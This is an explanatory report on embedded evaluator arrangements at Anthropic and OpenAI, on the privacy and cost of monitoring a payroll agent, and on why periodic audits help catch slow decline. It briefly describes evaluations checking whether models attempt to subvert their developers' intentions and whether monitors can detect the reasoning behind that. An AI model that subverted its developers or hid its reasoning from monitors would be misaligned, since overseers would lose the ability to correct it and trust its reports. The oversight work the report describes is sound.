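On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to using embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same pledge, but the two companies have since taken different approaches.

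Anthropic gave six METR employees employee-level access, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report of 15 October. They have office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may criticise these redactions publicly without revealing what they cover. These terms are an improvement on earlier negotiations, when both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, Reuters reported.

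Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic plans three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in that tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report.

Anthropic also chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group and that Anthropic will pay for the work. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Faculty may still do good work, but a favourable report from it will carry less weight than one from METR.

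OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people there for four months. They will test four claims, which resemble claims in a safety case:

- Training didn't reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests and simulated attacks don't bring out such behaviour.
- Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
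- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that access based on what each evaluation needs falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. He appears to be right, based on the published terms. A fixed list of claims makes it easier to see what Apollo has checked, but an evaluator with wider access is more likely to find something nobody thought to list.

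Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, while admitting that the parallel isn't perfect. The largest difference is that bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change, while METR can only publish. The developers also choose their evaluators and could end the arrangement. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027, which could set common terms for access, but that body would also belong to the companies.

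### Privacy and cost

Better monitoring usually means reading more of what people write. Employees who ask the payroll agent about sick pay or deductions may mention an illness or a divorce. Summaries of many conversations protect their privacy better, but can hide the single conversation in which somebody extracts a colleague's salary. Removing names isn't always enough, because the time and details of an agent's actions can identify the person who used it. The law or a customer's contract may also prevent a vendor from sharing its logs.

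The payroll company could have an automated monitor scan every conversation and show people only those it flags. It could delete the rest after a few months, as long as it keeps enough records to investigate problems discovered late. It should also tell employees that it does this.

If monitoring added 20% to computing costs, as OpenAI estimates its own does, a company that spends $10,000 a year running an agent would pay another $2,000, much less than the salary of the person who answers the alerts. Developers may also have to accept a slower or less capable model to keep its reasoning readable. Competition makes both harder to accept, and several of NIST's participants thought companies would avoid monitoring if it was too expensive.

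### The case for keeping periodic audits

Participants in NIST's workshops asked how monitoring differs from an audit. Monitoring tracks indicators the organisation has already chosen, while an auditor can check whether those indicators are the right ones, whether the logs are complete and whether anybody acted on last year's alarms. For the payroll agent, an auditor could secretly plant a fault and see how long the company takes to notice it. These checks don't have to happen every week, and the auditor's independence matters more than speed.

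A fixed review date also helps catch slow decline. Suppose the payroll company sets a new baseline each time it approves an update, and each of eight updates lowers accuracy by half a percentage point. The nightly test compares the agent only with its latest baseline, so no single drop looks serious. After the eighth update, accuracy has fallen from 96% to 92%, doubling the error rate since launch. An auditor who compares the agent with the original assessment would quickly find the decline.
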